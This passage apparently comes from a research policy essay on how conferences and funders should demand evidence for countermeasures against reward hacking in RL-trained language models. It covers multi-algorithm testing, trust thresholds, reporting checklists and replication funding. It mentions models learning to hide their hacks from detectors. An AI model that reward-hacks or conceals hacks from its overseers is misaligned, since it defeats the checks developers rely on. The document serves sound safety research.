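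Groups could meet the requirement by using smaller models or shorter training. A budget of 10,000 GPU-hours allows 1,000 GPU-hours for each of 10 runs, but only 111 for each of 90. Algorithms can change rank as models grow, as DAPO and GRPO did on Qwen3-VL, so a comparison of three algorithms on a tiny model may not hold for a larger one. A rule could avoid this by accepting one comparison on a much larger model in place of several on a small one. Reviewers would then have to judge whether the substitute was good enough, which is harder than counting algorithms.

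The same objection applies to realism more broadly. A countermeasure that works under four algorithms in one LeetCode environment may still fail when a model spends hours on a real codebase. Testing more algorithms on a small model barely improves predictions about a frontier model. A defender of the requirement could answer that small groups can't afford much realism but can afford to rule out countermeasures that fail as soon as someone changes the algorithm. That is a good reason to test two or three algorithms on a small model, but it doesn't justify testing six.

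Delay matters most for papers that report a danger. If a group finds that a common training method makes models hide their hacks, developers should hear about it before the group has ported the experiment to two more algorithms. Porting might take two weeks and running the grid another 11 days, plus a month if the group has to apply for public compute. A single well-checked run is enough to establish that a behaviour can occur, so a sensible rule would exempt claims of that kind. Researchers can also release a preprint before review, so a conference rule would do less harm than a funder's rule that covered preprints too.

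### Wrongly trusting and wrongly dropping a countermeasure

A requirement changes how often people make two kinds of mistake. They can trust a countermeasure that doesn't work in their setup, or drop one that does. If the first mistake costs k times as much as the second, a developer should rely on the countermeasure only when the probability that it works is above

$$\frac{k}{k+1}$$

If trusting a bad countermeasure is nine times as harmful as rejecting a good one, the threshold for trusting it is 90%. Suppose the probability that the countermeasure is good starts at 50% and each success under an unrelated algorithm triples the odds, as in the earlier example. Two successes then raise the probability to 90%. If trusting a bad countermeasure is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 99% and reaching it takes five successes.

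The size of k depends on how the developer uses the countermeasure. If it adds a penalty on detected hacks and keeps all its other safeguards, a useless penalty wastes some compute, but dropping a useful one leaves more hacking in the model, which could easily be worse. Adopting a useless penalty becomes much more serious if the developer stops checking for hacks by other means because the penalty seems to work. It is worse still if the penalty has taught the model to hide its hacks, since the developer might not discover the mistake for a long time.

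A rule that a countermeasure must succeed in every setting would lead researchers to reject many good ones, because poor tuning or bad luck can make a good countermeasure fail. The table uses the earlier success rates of 90% for countermeasures that work generally and 30% for setup-specific ones, and assumes results in different settings are independent.

| New settings in which it must succeed | Setup-specific countermeasures that pass | General countermeasures that fail |
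|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 19% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% |
| 8 (the rest of a nine-setting grid) | Under 0.01% | 57% |

Requiring success in eight new settings instead of three would keep out the last 3% of setup-specific countermeasures but reject another 30% of the good ones. Settings in a real grid share algorithms and coefficients, so both effects would be smaller in practice. Still, a conference that wants results from several settings should ask authors to report them without demanding success in all of them.

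There are also two reasons to be more demanding when a developer adopts a countermeasure than when a conference accepts a paper about it. A developer can require five successes before it relies on a countermeasure, but it can't test one it never hears about. And people who drop a good countermeasure rarely find out that they were wrong, because nobody goes on to use it.

### Lighter rules and who would do the work

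Conferences could require more evidence for broader claims. A paper with ten GRPO seeds could claim that a penalty reduced hacking in Qwen3-4B under GRPO, and its title and abstract would have to state that limit. A paper that claimed the penalty works across training algorithms would need to test several. Authors who made the narrow claim would not need any extra training runs. The drawback is that most authors would choose the narrow claim, and other people would cite the result without the qualification.

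Mandatory reporting is the easiest rule to defend. Hao and colleagues compared the checklists of eight conferences and found that papers reported GPU details more often where the checklist required them. They suspect that missing requirements explain part of the overall gap in reporting. Their finding is a correlation among a few conferences, which may differ in other ways.

A checklist for countermeasure papers needs careful wording, because some of Hao and colleagues' respondents had used several GPU clusters and reported only the one that supported the most experiments. It should ask for the total GPU-hours, including experiments left out of the paper, and for the number of runs started and finished in each arm. It should also ask what the seed controls, which training algorithm the authors used, and how they applied the KL penalty. A group with good logs could answer all of this in an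 hour.

A second group could run the replications instead of the original authors. It would be less likely to repeat their coding errors and would have less reason to want the result to hold. It could also wait until a countermeasure attracts interest, to avoid spending compute on forgotten ideas. Including a week of engineering, the 30-run test of a penalty under a second algorithm costs about $4,200 to $5,500, so a funder with $100,000 could pay for around 20 such tests a year. If AI agents did most of the porting, the funder could pay for 30 to 50.

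Existing programmes don't always suit replications. The UK Gateway route offers more than enough compute for one, and its scope includes testing algorithms and code. But UKRI's assessors also ask applicants to explain the novelty or innovation in their use of AI, which is awkward to answer when the aim is to repeat an experiment as exactly as possible. A separate route for replications would avoid this problem. If each award were about 500 GPU-hours, the compute in one Gateway award would cover 20 of them.

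Small groups would then be free to look for new loopholes and countermeasures and to make narrow claims about them. Fellows could run confirmation tests, which fit easily into 12 weeks. Government institutes and developers would run the tests on large models, since few others can afford them. Developers could also make other groups' tests more useful by publishing which training algorithm they use and how they apply the KL penalty. If they consider that too sensitive, they could test promising countermeasures in their own setup and publish only the hack rates with and without them.
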